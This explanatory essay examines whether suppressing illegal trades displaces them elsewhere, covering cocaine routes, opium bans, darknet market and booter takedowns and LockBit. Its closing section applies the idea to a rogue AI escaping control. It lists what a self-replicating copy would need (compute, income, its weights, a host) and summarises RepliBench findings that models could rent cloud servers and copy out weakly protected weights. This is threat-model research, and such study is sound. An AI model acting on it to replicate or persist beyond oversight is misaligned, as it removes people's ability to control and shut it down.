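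In September 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to seek regional allies' approval for such attacks, but said the United States would still "blow up ships if need be". The campaign has made it harder to find out where the cocaine is going. Investigators used to rely on informants in low-level smuggling jobs to learn about routes and build cases against senior traffickers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they are now pulling these informants back because an American strike could kill them.

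## How much of a suppressed trade moves elsewhere

Seizures and price changes can show that part of a trade has moved, but they rarely show how much. Economic theory can narrow down what to expect. The United Nations Development Programme in Colombia, quoted in *Popping the Balloon Effect* (Windle and Farrell, 2012), explained that the balloon effect occurs because eradication in one area makes the drug scarcer and raises its price, and people elsewhere then plant more, since starting a field costs them little. How much of the loss they replace depends on how strongly growers and buyers respond to the price.

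### A formula for leakage

Suppose regions A and B supply the same market, and the authorities in A destroy a small part of A's output. The price rises until three responses together make up for the lost quantity: the remaining producers in A supply more, producers in B supply more, and buyers use less. The leakage rate L is the share of the lost quantity that B's extra supply replaces.

How much of a suppressed trade moves elsewhere depends on three kinds of quantity. A region's market share, s, is the fraction of the total supply that it produces. Its supply elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which its output grows when the price rises by 1 percent. The size of the demand elasticity, η, is the percentage by which buyers cut their consumption when the price rises by 1 percent.

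If the price rises by p percent, producers in A add ε_A·s_A·p percent of the market's total, producers in B add ε_B·s_B·p percent, and buyers give up η·p percent. These amounts have to add up to the quantity destroyed. Dividing B's part by the sum cancels out p and leaves:

L = ε_B·s_B / (ε_A·s_A + ε_B·s_B + η)

The example below is only illustrative, because the supply elasticities of illegal drugs are mostly guesswork. In it, each region has half the market (s_B = 0.5), nobody in region A replants (ε_A = 0), and η is 0.5, the value used earlier for cocaine.

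| Supply elasticity in B | Leakage rate | If A loses 10 tonnes, B adds | Buyers use less by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.3 tonnes | 6.7 tonnes |
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.7 tonnes | 3.3 tonnes |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes |

The balloon effect is the limiting case. As ε_B grows without limit, B can supply any amount at the old price, so L approaches 1 and buyers see no change in price or quantity. L is also 1 if buyers never cut back and nobody in A replants, even when B's growers respond only weakly to price, because the price keeps rising until they have replaced all the lost supply.

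If growers in A replant, L is lower, but only because they reverse part of the cut themselves. With both supply elasticities at 2, A's growers replace 40 percent of the destroyed crop, B's growers replace another 40 percent, and consumption falls by the remaining 20 percent. A's output is then down by 60 percent of what the authorities destroyed, and B has replaced two-thirds of that decline, the same share as when nobody in A replanted. Crop surveys measure only the net decline, so a leakage rate based on them will be higher than one based on the area sprayed.

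The right value of η depends on where in the supply chain the authorities act. Coca leaf made up about 0.35 percent of the retail price of cocaine in 1992. If dealers pass on a higher leaf price dollar for dollar, a 1 percent rise reduces cocaine use by less than 0.002 percent. With η that small, the leakage rate is 0.99 even when ε_B is only 0.5. Cocaine already landed in the United States made up 12 percent of the retail price, so on the same assumptions its leakage rate is about 0.8. If dealers instead add a fixed percentage to what they pay, η is 0.5 and the leakage rate is 0.33 at every stage.

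Peru and Bolivia did not replace all the coca fields that Colombia lost between 2000 and 2010, although the first assumption implies that almost any field destroyed will reappear somewhere. Growers and refiners were getting more cocaine out of each hectare, so the trade needed less land. The formula does not account for this.

### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is time. Growers in B can't clear land and raise a crop immediately, so ε_B may be 0.5 in the first year and 10 a few years later. In the example, the leakage rate would then rise from 0.33 to 0.91 with no change in enforcement, and an evaluation that stopped after twelve months would miss most of the displacement.

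The formula also leaves out new entrants. A region with no market share has an s of zero, so the formula assigns it none of the displaced trade, however well placed it is. It would have predicted no shift of cocaine trafficking to Guinea-Bissau. It also ignores learning, although traffickers who lose one method can find a better one. And because it measures only tonnes, it misses the killings among traffickers that a shortage can cause even where no trade has moved.

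Aziani (2026), who reviewed Reuter's work, describes enforcement as a "stochastic tax", a loss that falls on some traffickers and not others by chance. Such a tax reduces output in A only if suppliers there respond to lower earnings. If they don't (ε_A = 0), they keep producing as before and nothing moves to B. By contrast, when the authorities destroy crops, the same lack of response in A gives the highest leakage.

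The formula also assumes that enforcement in B stays the same. Garzon Vergara calls the displacement of budget priorities the "short-sheet effect", which can leave one problem uncovered when money goes to another. If police move from B to A, their absence may let the trade in B grow, whatever happens to the price.

For ordinary values, L lies between 0 and 1, so a crackdown in A cannot discourage producers in B. However, criminologists often find that crime falls near places where police have stepped up their efforts.

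### Evidence from other crimes

Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention in 2009. Such projects make a crime harder or riskier to commit, for example by closing off streets or improving security at cash machines. The evaluations allowed 574 separate checks for crime moving to another place, time, target, method or offense. Of these, 26 percent found displacement and 27 percent found diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the checks:

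| What might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the place category. Across the other four categories, displacement appeared in 28 percent of the checks and diffusion in 17 percent. The review is therefore weaker evidence against offenders changing their method or offense than against them moving to the next street.

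The 26 percent is the share of checks that found displacement, not a leakage rate of 0.26, and a check that found two displaced burglaries counts as much as one that found two hundred. Only 13 of the studies allowed the amount of displaced crime to be compared with the reduction in crime. In those, spatial displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction, which puts the typical leakage rate below 1 but does not narrow it much further. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises treating the figures only as a general guide.

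Other reviews agree that full displacement is unusual. In 1993 Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies. A year later Hesseling found at least some displacement in 60 percent of 55 studies and none in the rest. Evaluators of a British neighborhood renewal program found diffusion of benefits in 23 percent of the 383 zones around the program's areas and displacement in 2 percent. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues considered diffusion more likely than displacement when policing is aimed at particular places (*Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, 2011).

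These findings apply only partly to cocaine. When better security makes a casual shoplifter give up, nobody offers another thief more money to take his place, whereas a cocaine buyer who loses his supplier will offer more to another one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals and people who commit crimes for money to be the most likely to move, and both descriptions fit traffickers. It also warns that researchers can miss displacement when offenders go to a jurisdiction that provides no data, as a trafficker who leaves the country may do.

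Aili Malm and George Tita found that police "green teams" that worked only on marijuana growing reduced it without significant displacement to surrounding areas. This agrees with the municipal studies of coca spraying in Colombia, but neither kind of study would detect extra planting farther away.

### The case against the balloon

Windle and Farrell think the balloon metaphor makes enforcement look more futile than it is. They object most to the word "merely" in the common claim that police "merely" move the trade around. Traffickers had presumably chosen the best route they could find, so if they move, they must travel farther and find new contacts and hiding places. Some cannot manage this and quit. Others continue on a smaller scale and are easier to catch. The rest recover, but only after spending time and money.

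This describes well what happens to individual traffickers, but it does not mean that users get less cocaine. A cost that ruins a pilot or a small exporter can still be too small for buyers to notice. In the 1990s, for example, higher fees for pilots who flew coca paste out of Peru added at most about half a percent to the American retail price.

They also point out that the effects of a crackdown can begin before it starts, if publicity scares people off, and continue after it ends. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman found that street dealers were slow to return after the police left because they could not be sure the police had gone. He concluded that police should move between areas instead of staying in one. It is less clear how this would work for a crop, because dealers can easily watch and wait on a street corner, while the price of coca leaf is the same across a town.

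Windle and Farrell's most ambitious claim is the "containment hypothesis", which holds that the drug trade would have grown far more without enforcement. They reason that growth in air travel, container shipping and agricultural knowledge has made the trade easier. They concede that nobody can know how large it would have been. The hypothesis therefore has the same weakness as the vaguer forms of the balloon effect, because it fits any amount of growth as long as one can imagine more.

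Officials still use the metaphor under a slightly different name. Miron (2026) approvingly quotes Jürgen Ebner, the acting head of the European police agency Europol, who warned of a "waterbed effect" as smugglers avoided Europe's major ports and dropped cocaine at sea. According to the same Cato Institute post, European street prices for cocaine fell by 18 percent between 2014 and 2024 while purity rose by 44 percent, which made a pure gram about 43 percent cheaper. With supply growing that fast, smugglers would probably have tried new landing places even without the searches at the ports.

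### What ties traffickers to a route

Reuter gives a more useful account of mobility in his chapter of LSE IDEAS's *Ending the Drug Wars*. Smugglers pick the route with the lowest total cost, including bribes, lost cargo and what they pay couriers for risking prison. Suppose that moving a kilogram through Honduras costs $3,000 and the next cheapest route costs $4,000. A crackdown that adds $500 to the Honduran route will not divert anything, but one that adds $1,500 may divert nearly everything. The same pressure can therefore displace almost all of the trade in one country and none in another, depending on how much more the next cheapest route costs.

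Part of a route's advantage is local knowledge that a smuggler can't use elsewhere. Someone who has learned which Honduran colonels keep their word may still find Honduras cheaper than other routes after the government toughens its sentences. Family ties and a shared language can also keep smugglers on a route. Reuter therefore expects traffic to move late and only in part.

Drugs also tend to follow legal trade and migration. Between 2006 and 2011, 40 to 70 percent of the cocaine seized in Portugal came from Brazil, a former Portuguese colony, but less than 10 percent of the seized cocaine headed for Spain did. Nigerians became important traffickers although their country is far from any major producer or market. Reuter attributes this partly to corrupt airports, low wages and a large Nigerian population abroad.

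In *Can production and trafficking of illicit drugs be reduced or merely shifted?*, Reuter (2008) noted that a few poor nations had produced most of the world's cocaine and heroin for 25 years. One would expect more turnover if growing could move anywhere, and in 1985 he had called the list of possible drug-producing countries "readily expandable". In the 2008 paper, he also admitted that he could not explain why smugglers' margins were so high or why tougher interdiction seemed to have so little effect.

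Published cases are biased toward displacement because new routes make news, while governments rarely publish enough about a crackdown for anyone to notice, two or three years later, that the traffic stayed where it was. Reuter offers Mexico after 2006 as a possible counterexample. President Calderón's campaign was intense, and trafficking in Central America increased, but Mexico remained the route into the United States. Traffickers may have mainly moved their cocaine stocks and safe havens south.

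His best example of displacement, the shift from the Netherlands Antilles to West Africa, can be roughly quantified. Dutch authorities arrested 1,300 couriers in 2001, an estimated 5 percent of the total, which implies 26,000 couriers. If each carried one or two kilograms, they brought in 26 to 52 tonnes a year. After the Dutch began systematic searches in December 2003, the number of couriers caught fell from 483 in the second quarter of 2004 to 17 in the third quarter of 2006, so the route had nearly closed. The UNODC estimates that the cocaine going to Europe through West Africa grew from 3 tonnes in 2004 to 47 in 2007.

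That increase of 44 tonnes is large enough to account for full displacement. By 2010, however, the West African flow had fallen to 18 tonnes, only 15 more than in 2004, which would mean a leakage rate of 0.3 to 0.6 for this route. These figures assume that the Dutch searches caused all of the growth. The estimates are also shaky. For 2007, American officials thought 70 percent of Europe's cocaine came through West Africa, while UNODC put it at 25 percent.

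### Turkish opium

A drug crop can disappear from a country for good. Turkey was once among the world's largest sources of illegal opium, the dried poppy juice used to make morphine and heroin. Most of it came from farmers who grew poppies legally for medicine and sold part of the harvest to smugglers. They had to sell to a state monopoly, but the government relied on them to declare their expected yields. Black-market buyers also paid more and came to the village.

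Controls tightened during the 1960s, and in 1971 a military government banned all opium production. Many Turks saw the ban as giving in to the United States, and in 1974 an elected government allowed poppy growing again in seven provinces. Farmers could no longer cut the pods to collect the juice. They had to sell the crushed plant, known as poppy straw, to the state, which extracts morphine from it with expensive machinery. Each farmer needs a license, and the head of his village has to vouch for him and is held responsible for any diversion.

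Windle (2016), in *Preventing the diversion of Turkish opium*, concludes that almost no Turkish opium has reached the black market since 1972. Transform (2017), a British group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, quotes UNODC as saying that nobody reported seizing opium from Turkish poppies between 1974 and 2003. India still lets its farmers collect opium juice from poppies, and its government estimates that about 10 percent is diverted. Turkey did much less to stop traffickers, and heroin made elsewhere continued to cross the country.

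It is much harder to say whether world supply fell. The usual story is that Mexico filled the gap, and by 1975 Mexican smugglers did supply 70 to 80 percent of American heroin imports. But most of the Turkish decline came before the ban. An American government committee estimated how much opium farmers diverted each year:

| Year | Diverted opium (tonnes) | Share of the crop |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 205 | 69.5% |
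| 1968 | 137 | 52.3% |
| 1969 | 110 | 46.5% |
| 1970 | 80 | 58% |
| 1971 | 49 | 26% |

By these figures, the amount had already fallen by three-quarters between 1967 and 1971. Windle (2014), in *A very gradual suppression*, infers that either the ban had little effect on world or regional output, or the displacement happened in the 1960s rather than in the mid-1970s, as most accounts say.

The estimated leakage rate to Mexico depends heavily on the starting date. Before its own spraying campaign, Mexico exported about 6.5 tons of heroin a year. A kilogram of heroin takes about ten kilograms of opium, so these exports required around 65 tonnes of opium. That is a third more than Turkey's diversion in 1971, but less than a third of its diversion in 1967. So even if Turkish controls had caused all of Mexico's production, the leakage rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to above 1. The Turkish figures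 are also uncertain, with other estimates of the share diverted in the late 1960s and early 1970s ranging from 5 percent to two-thirds.

### Other countries that stopped growing opium

*Successful Illicit Opium Production Suppression Interventions* (Windle, 2011) describes nine national successes, two each in China and Iran and one each in Turkey, Thailand, Pakistan, Vietnam and Laos. Not all nine lasted, as China and Iran appear twice because opium came back after their first campaigns. Even so, Geopium, a website on the geography of drugs, goes too far for individual countries when it states that bans and forced eradication have not lastingly reduced illegal opium production anywhere in the world.

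Windle studied governments that had succeeded in suppressing drug crops and found that every one considered suppression to be in its own interest, controlled the growing areas, could monitor farmers and enforced the law. In all but two cases, farmers also got something they valued for giving up the crop. Windle calls all five factors necessary, but the last cannot be strictly necessary, because two governments succeeded without it. Since he selected only successes, the comparison also cannot show whether countries that failed had the same advantages. His findings do help explain why suppression was so difficult in Colombia, where guerrillas controlled much of the land under coca.

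Successful suppression often harmed farmers. Vietnam's opium output fell from 90 tonnes in 1990 to two in 2001, according to Windle (2012) in *The Suppression of Illicit Opium Production in Viet Nam*. The state promised to help farmers find another living, but Windle found that few received this help and that farmers stopped growing opium mainly because of surveillance and the threat of punishment. During China's campaign of 1906 to 1917, officials destroyed villagers' property, confiscated their land and tortured people in public, as Windle (2013) describes in *Harms Caused by China's 1906-17 Opium Suppression Intervention*. Thailand relied more on developing other sources of income, and Brookings (2016) calls its approach a model of humane crop suppression.

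Countries that suppressed their own drug production did not necessarily reduce the world's supply. Windle and Farrell mention the view that the decline in Thailand encouraged production in neighboring Laos and perhaps, later, in Afghanistan. Communist China is the strongest candidate for a reduction that was not simply replaced elsewhere. Within about a decade, it eliminated its opium trade, which had been the world's largest in both production and consumption, so Chinese demand no longer raised the price paid to growers in other countries. World opiate consumption was well below its 1900 level by 1960, though historians disagree about how much of the decline was due to drug controls.

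Today users can also switch to synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, which are made without poppies. In the leakage formula, this switch would count as a fall in demand for heroin and reduce L, even if just as many people were taking opioids.

### When to expect high leakage

| Condition | Effect on leakage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions can expand cheaply | Raises it | A small price increase brings out a lot of new supply |
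| Other regions already have most of the market | Raises it | In the example with ε_B = 0.5, L is 0.09 if B supplies a tenth of the market and 0.47 if it supplies nine-tenths |
| The suppressed stage is a small part of the final price | Raises it | Users hardly notice the higher cost, so they keep buying |
| Suppliers have years to adjust | Raises it | They can plant new fields and find new partners |
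| Business depends on local contacts | Lowers it | Established traffickers would have to rebuild them |
| Enforcement also frightens suppliers elsewhere | Lowers it | They hold back although the price has risen |
| Demand falls at the same time | Lowers it | Lost supply no longer pushes the price up as much |

Cocaine meets the first four conditions better than most illegal trades. Local contacts matter more in smuggling than in farming, which may be one reason the route stayed in Mexico through several crackdowns while coca growing moved between countries.

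### When full displacement is still worth it

Windle and Farrell open with the story of a European interior minister whose adviser warned him that preventing a crime in one place might only move it to another. He replied, "Try to displace it as far as the border." This is reasonable from a national point of view. The Thai government achieved several of its aims by ending opium growing at home, whether or not farmers abroad grew more to replace it.

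A country that loses its drug trade can benefit greatly. In a chapter for LSE IDEAS, Mejía and Restrepo cite an estimate that the growth of illegal drug markets between 1994 and 2008 led to about 3,800 additional homicides a year in Colombia. If all of that growth had happened elsewhere, the leakage rate would have been 1 and American users would have had just as much cocaine, but many Colombians would not have been killed.

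If the trade had not shifted to Mexico, other people might have died instead. Criminologists who favor "deflection" want the authorities to anticipate where crime will move and steer it to where it does the least damage. Reuter's 2008 paper lists "strategic location" among its unconventional options for drug control. If a tonne of cocaine does half as much harm in the new country as in the old one, moving the trade reduces total harm even if all of it moves. If it does twice as much, the crackdown reduces total harm only when less than half of the trade moves.

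Weak police and officials who are cheap to bribe attract traffickers to the places where they can do the most harm. Guinea-Bissau was poor and had no police or military capable of dealing with the smugglers who began using its landing strips. Reuter writes that the Dutch crackdown "has cost West African development dearly".

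## What happens after police take down online criminal services

Someone who loses a criminal website can register a new address within hours and reach customers anywhere, while a cocaine smuggler who loses a route has to find new pilots, landing strips and officials to bribe. One might therefore expect police action online to displace nearly all the criminal activity at once. Researchers can test this more easily than with cocaine because they can count sellers, visits and attacks week by week.

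### The drug markets closed in 2014

Darknet drug markets work much like eBay. Sellers post listings on a site that people can reach only through Tor, software that hides the location of users and servers. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency and leave reviews, and a seller's main asset is a record of good reviews.

In November 2014, police forces from 17 countries closed many online criminal services in Operation Onymous, including three sizable drug markets, Silk Road 2, Hydra and Cloud-Nine. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, compared these three with two large markets that stayed open, Agora and Evolution. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6 percent were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8 percent after twelve weeks. Of the dealers who had sold only on Agora or Evolution, 81 percent were still selling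 there after twelve weeks.

Almost all the dealers from the closed markets seemed to have quit, yet the trade recovered. The number of reviews, a rough measure of sales, fell for about nine weeks and then climbed well past its old level. Prices barely moved. Some of the missing dealers probably came back under new names. The researchers could not detect them because they searched for identical or similar names. Others may have moved to smaller markets or sold on the street, and newcomers could have replaced those who had quit.

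Agora and Evolution also lost dealers and sales at first, although the police had not taken them down. The researchers count this as a diffusion of benefits, but it lasted only a month or two. That estimate is imprecise because they write that the number of active dealers had almost recovered within a month, but place this near the end of the data, in March 2015, when describing the chart. An independent researcher, Gwern Branwen, collected the data by copying the sites' pages irregularly and incompletely, so only the broad trends are reliable.

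*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, a study of 39 markets, found 627 fewer seller names after Operation Onymous and 910 fewer after Evolution closed without police involvement. Evolution was the largest market, so a bigger drop is unsurprising, but the comparison gives no sign that police involvement itself frightened sellers away.

### The Hansa trap

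*Lost in the Dream* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) describes how the FBI shut down AlphaBay, then a leading market, in early July 2017 without announcing it. Many of its users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that the Dutch police were secretly running. The police had turned off the encryption of private messages, so they could read buyers' street addresses. After 27 days they closed Hansa and announced the operation.

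Dream Market gained the most. Its forum had been adding about 20 users a day, and from July it added more than 60. Van Wegberg and Verburgh used a search engine that covered many darknet markets to look up the 220 sellers who joined in July and August. They searched by username and by PGP key, a code that buyers use to encrypt messages to a seller and that the seller can use to prove his identity on other sites.

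| Earlier activity of new Dream Market sellers | Share |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
| None that could be traced | 40% |

The article's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40 percent, but its chart shows 50 percent, and only the chart's figure is consistent with the 131 sellers with a traceable past. A third of those sellers had changed their username, their key or both.

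Sellers from AlphaBay arrived quickly after it closed, but their number leveled off around the time the police revealed that they had been running Hansa. From then on, more of the new sellers had no traceable past. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many were experienced sellers who had abandoned their names, keys and reviews because the police might have connected them to evidence. Such sellers can keep trading, but they have to build a new reputation.

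Real newcomers would also have no traceable past, however, and the researchers don't report how many such sellers there were in an ordinary month. The small number from Hansa is weak evidence, since Hansa had been a minor market. The study covers only sellers who used Dream Market's forum. About 128 of them had sold on AlphaBay, which had more than 40,000 sellers according to the American attorney general. Many of those accounts were probably inactive, and he had an interest in making the operation look big, but most of AlphaBay's sellers clearly either stopped selling or went somewhere other than Dream Market's forum.

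In *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web*, Chua (2021) found better evidence that the Hansa operation did more than relocate sellers. He treated a larger gain from a good reputation on Dream Market as a sign of lower trust, because buyers who distrust a market in general should care more about a seller's record. By this measure, closing AlphaBay did not significantly reduce trust, but secretly running Hansa did. If so, the police increased the value of a good reputation while also giving sellers a reason to abandon theirs.

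Without such a reason, sellers can take their reputations with them. When police took down the Archetyp market in June 2025, sellers reappeared on forums within hours, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*. They posted messages signed with their PGP keys to prove they were the same people. After Hansa, this carried a risk because the same key could link a seller to messages the police had read.

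### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Services called "booters" sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. In one common method, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured computers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the computers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers can count attacks without relying on data from the booters by setting up decoy computers that receive these requests.

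*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used several years of these records to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, based on the long-term trend and the time of year, and then measured how far the actual number fell below this. The model works with logarithms, so its figure of −0.393 for an FBI operation in December 2018 means that attacks were at e^−0.393, or about 68 percent, of the expected level. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to later operations.

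| Date | Action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its section for booters | −30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police seized the booter Webstresser and arrested its alleged administrators | −21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | American authorities seized 49 addresses, with arrests in the United States and Britain | −20 to −40% | About 6 weeks at most |
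| May 2023 | American authorities seized 13 more | No clear effect | – |

The first three estimates come from Collier and colleagues, who looked for unusual dips and then noticed that they matched known events. A match found this way may be chance, as with the Pentagon's study of cocaine prices. The largest dip in the booter data, 40 percent for eight weeks, followed a court sentence and other actions in October 2018. It is hard to see why these would have discouraged more attacks than the seizure of 15 addresses two months later. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic data from internet companies and also found a temporary but smaller drop after the December 2018 operation.

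Differences between countries are more convincing evidence. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Since most attackers seem to choose victims in their own country, the advertisements probably caused the difference. Vu and colleagues say the advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, but their effect disappeared soon after they ended.

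#### Where the customers went

The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters. As the market recovered, the third held about 60 percent of it, and much of the business had therefore moved to a competitor. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

Four years later, booters moved to new addresses even faster. The December 2022 seizures hit 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 never did. In May 2023 the authorities seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which they had hit before. All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

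Most customers of the sites seized in December did not move to their replacements. The seized sites had attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while the replacements settled at about 5,000. Yet the number of attacks returned to its old level within about six weeks, so the leakage rate measured by attacks soon approached 1, though some growth might have happened anyway. The recovery came mainly from small new booters, not from the largest ones taking over the customers. Attackers may also have switched methods. Vu and colleagues found significant drops in attacks that use forged addresses, which booters often sell, but not in other attacks.

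The December 2022 takedown may have reduced attacks by less than estimated. Attacks often decrease around Christmas, and two of the four sources showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no comparable operation.

The booters themselves are one of the four sources. About three-quarters of them publish running totals of their attacks, which their operators have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Collier and colleagues checked these totals for signs that they were made up and excluded a booter whose figures were regularly multiples of 1,000. The totals correlated moderately (0.47) with the decoy data. But in late 2022 the booters' totals implied about 55 million attacks a week, while one network of decoys recorded about 45,000. Some difference is expected because the decoys record only one kind of attack, but a gap this large means the booters' totals are useful at best for following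 changes over time.

The other sources are not entirely neutral either. Netscout, which supplied attack records, sells protection against attacks. Vu and colleagues had helped the police by testing and ranking booters before the seizures, so they had some interest in the seizures succeeding. That makes their finding that the effect was brief more credible.

#### Fake booters

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters before the December 2022 seizures. Visitors who registered got a warning instead of a way to launch attacks, and police later visited a few of them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that the wider aim was to make customers worry that any new booter might belong to the police.

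This was a milder version of the Hansa trap, and it seems to have done less. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after a week of heavy traffic. Customers who have paid a few dollars also have less to lose than a drug seller with years of good reviews. Vu and colleagues found, however, that people on HackForums were more afraid of arrest than five years earlier and far less likely to claim that booters were legal. Two operators of seized booters openly gave up and tried to sell their software or find freelance work. These are signs of lost trust, but attacks recovered quickly, so enough people must still have been willing to buy.

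### Suppliers that many services share

Many small booters only take orders, which they send automatically to a larger booter that carries out the attacks. When police closed Webstresser in April 2018, other booters also disappeared, probably because they had depended on it. After the December 2022 seizures, Vu and colleagues recorded the automated orders still arriving at the seized addresses, and the ten busiest addresses received 97 percent of them. A small booter can replace its web address in an hour, but if it loses its supplier, it can't sell attacks until it finds another.

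Customers also need a way to find booters and pay them. HackForums was the main place to advertise them until its owner closed the section after a call from an FBI agent. Attacks then stayed low for 13 weeks, longer than after any of the seizures. A replacement forum attracted fewer than 800 members. The closure probably partly explains the lull, but it is hard to say how much, because police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in the weeks before.

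Collier and colleagues also mention an earlier study of vDOS, a large booter that lost its PayPal accounts. Switching to bitcoin was a small obstacle, but only 11 percent of the customers who had paid through PayPal did so. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

Booters can also replace shared suppliers over time. Of the addresses seized in December 2022, 88 percent had been registered with companies in the United States, where the FBI could easily reach them, compared with 69 percent of the 13 seized in May 2023. The numbers are small, but they suggest that operators had begun to look for registrars abroad.

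### LockBit and the ransom trade

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Most ransomware groups also steal data and threaten to publish it. LockBit, one of the largest groups for several years, let independent criminals called affiliates use its software in return for a share of the ransoms. Affiliates could take their skills to another group, as contract pilots could in the cocaine trade.

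In February 2024 Operation Cronos, an international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took control of LockBit's servers and the website where it published stolen data. The police used the website to publish information about LockBit, and warned affiliates who logged in that they had been identified in its records. They also reported finding data that victims had paid to have deleted. In May they named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as LockBit's leader, and the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him, which made it legally risky for victims to pay.

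Vu and colleagues note that LockBit was back online within a week, so the operation was no better than the booter seizures at keeping a service offline. But LockBit also needed affiliates to trust it to protect their identities and victims to believe its promises, and a new server could not restore that trust. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* ranked LockBit 35th among ransomware groups, down from first in its previous report, and ranked a group called Qilin first.

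The damage to LockBit did not last. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 163 LockBit victims in the first three months of 2026, the fourth-highest total of any group. All groups together listed 2,122 victims, up from 977 in the first quarter of 2024. The increase of 1,145 is larger than the total for all groups in that earlier quarter, so business displaced from LockBit can explain only part of it.

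Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransom payments fell by 8 percent in 2025 to about $820 million, while the number of attacks that groups claimed rose by 50 percent (Bashir 2026). The average payment per claimed attack must therefore have fallen by about 39 percent (0.92/1.5 = 0.61). Payments had also fallen in 2024, the year of Operation Cronos. According to TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*, only 28 percent of ransom demands now led to payment, a record low. However, the median payment was almost five times as high as in 2024.

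Fewer victims may be paying partly because they distrust the groups' promises. Chainalysis also credits victims' better response to attacks, and the totals don't show how much of the decline is due to this and how much to police work. Check Point counts victims listed on the groups' own websites, which mainly name organizations that have not paid, so its count rises when more victims refuse to pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Groups can also invent victims to look stronger.

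Most of these figures also come from companies that sell ransomware protection or payment-tracing services, so they benefit when the threat looks serious. But their payment estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that such companies count only payments they can link to crime with near certainty. They often find more later, and Chainalysis has already revised its 2024 total to $892 million. If it raises the 2025 figure by 9 percent, that year's decline will disappear.

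## Whether a suppressed rogue AI would relocate

About half of the booters that American authorities took down in December 2022 came back under new addresses. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts and keeps itself running outside the control of any person entitled to direct it, might do the same. The argument that it would has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Authorities can suppress the system only in some countries or on some platforms.
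2. The system can move elsewhere, or another system can take its place.
3. Whatever kept the system running is still available elsewhere.
4. Therefore it reappears elsewhere.

The conclusion does not quite follow. A system that can move may still fail to, and the premises give no idea of how much would return or how soon. It is also unclear what "it" refers to, because three different things could turn up elsewhere:

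- A copy: the same trained model runs on other computers.
- A successor: a different model does the same things because the same opportunity exists.
- Developers: companies leave a strict country and build their models in a more permissive one.

The suppressed system would have survived only if a copy of it still existed. A successor counts as displacement only if the suppression helped cause it. If another company would have built a similar model anyway, the leakage rate is zero, even though the danger has returned. Developers who move abroad may never produce a rogue AI.

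### What a copy would need

A drug trade needs customers, suppliers and weakly policed territory. A copy of a rogue AI would need computing hardware, an income to pay for it, access to its own weights (the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves) and a host who is willing to run it or doesn't know they are running it.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) designed *RepliBench* around similar requirements. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, starting copies on other computers and keeping them running for long periods. In the first round, five leading models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out weights protected only by simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that companies run on new customers and setting up copies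 that would last. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

UK AISI found that several of these abilities had improved by the third quarter of 2025, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the increases as fast.

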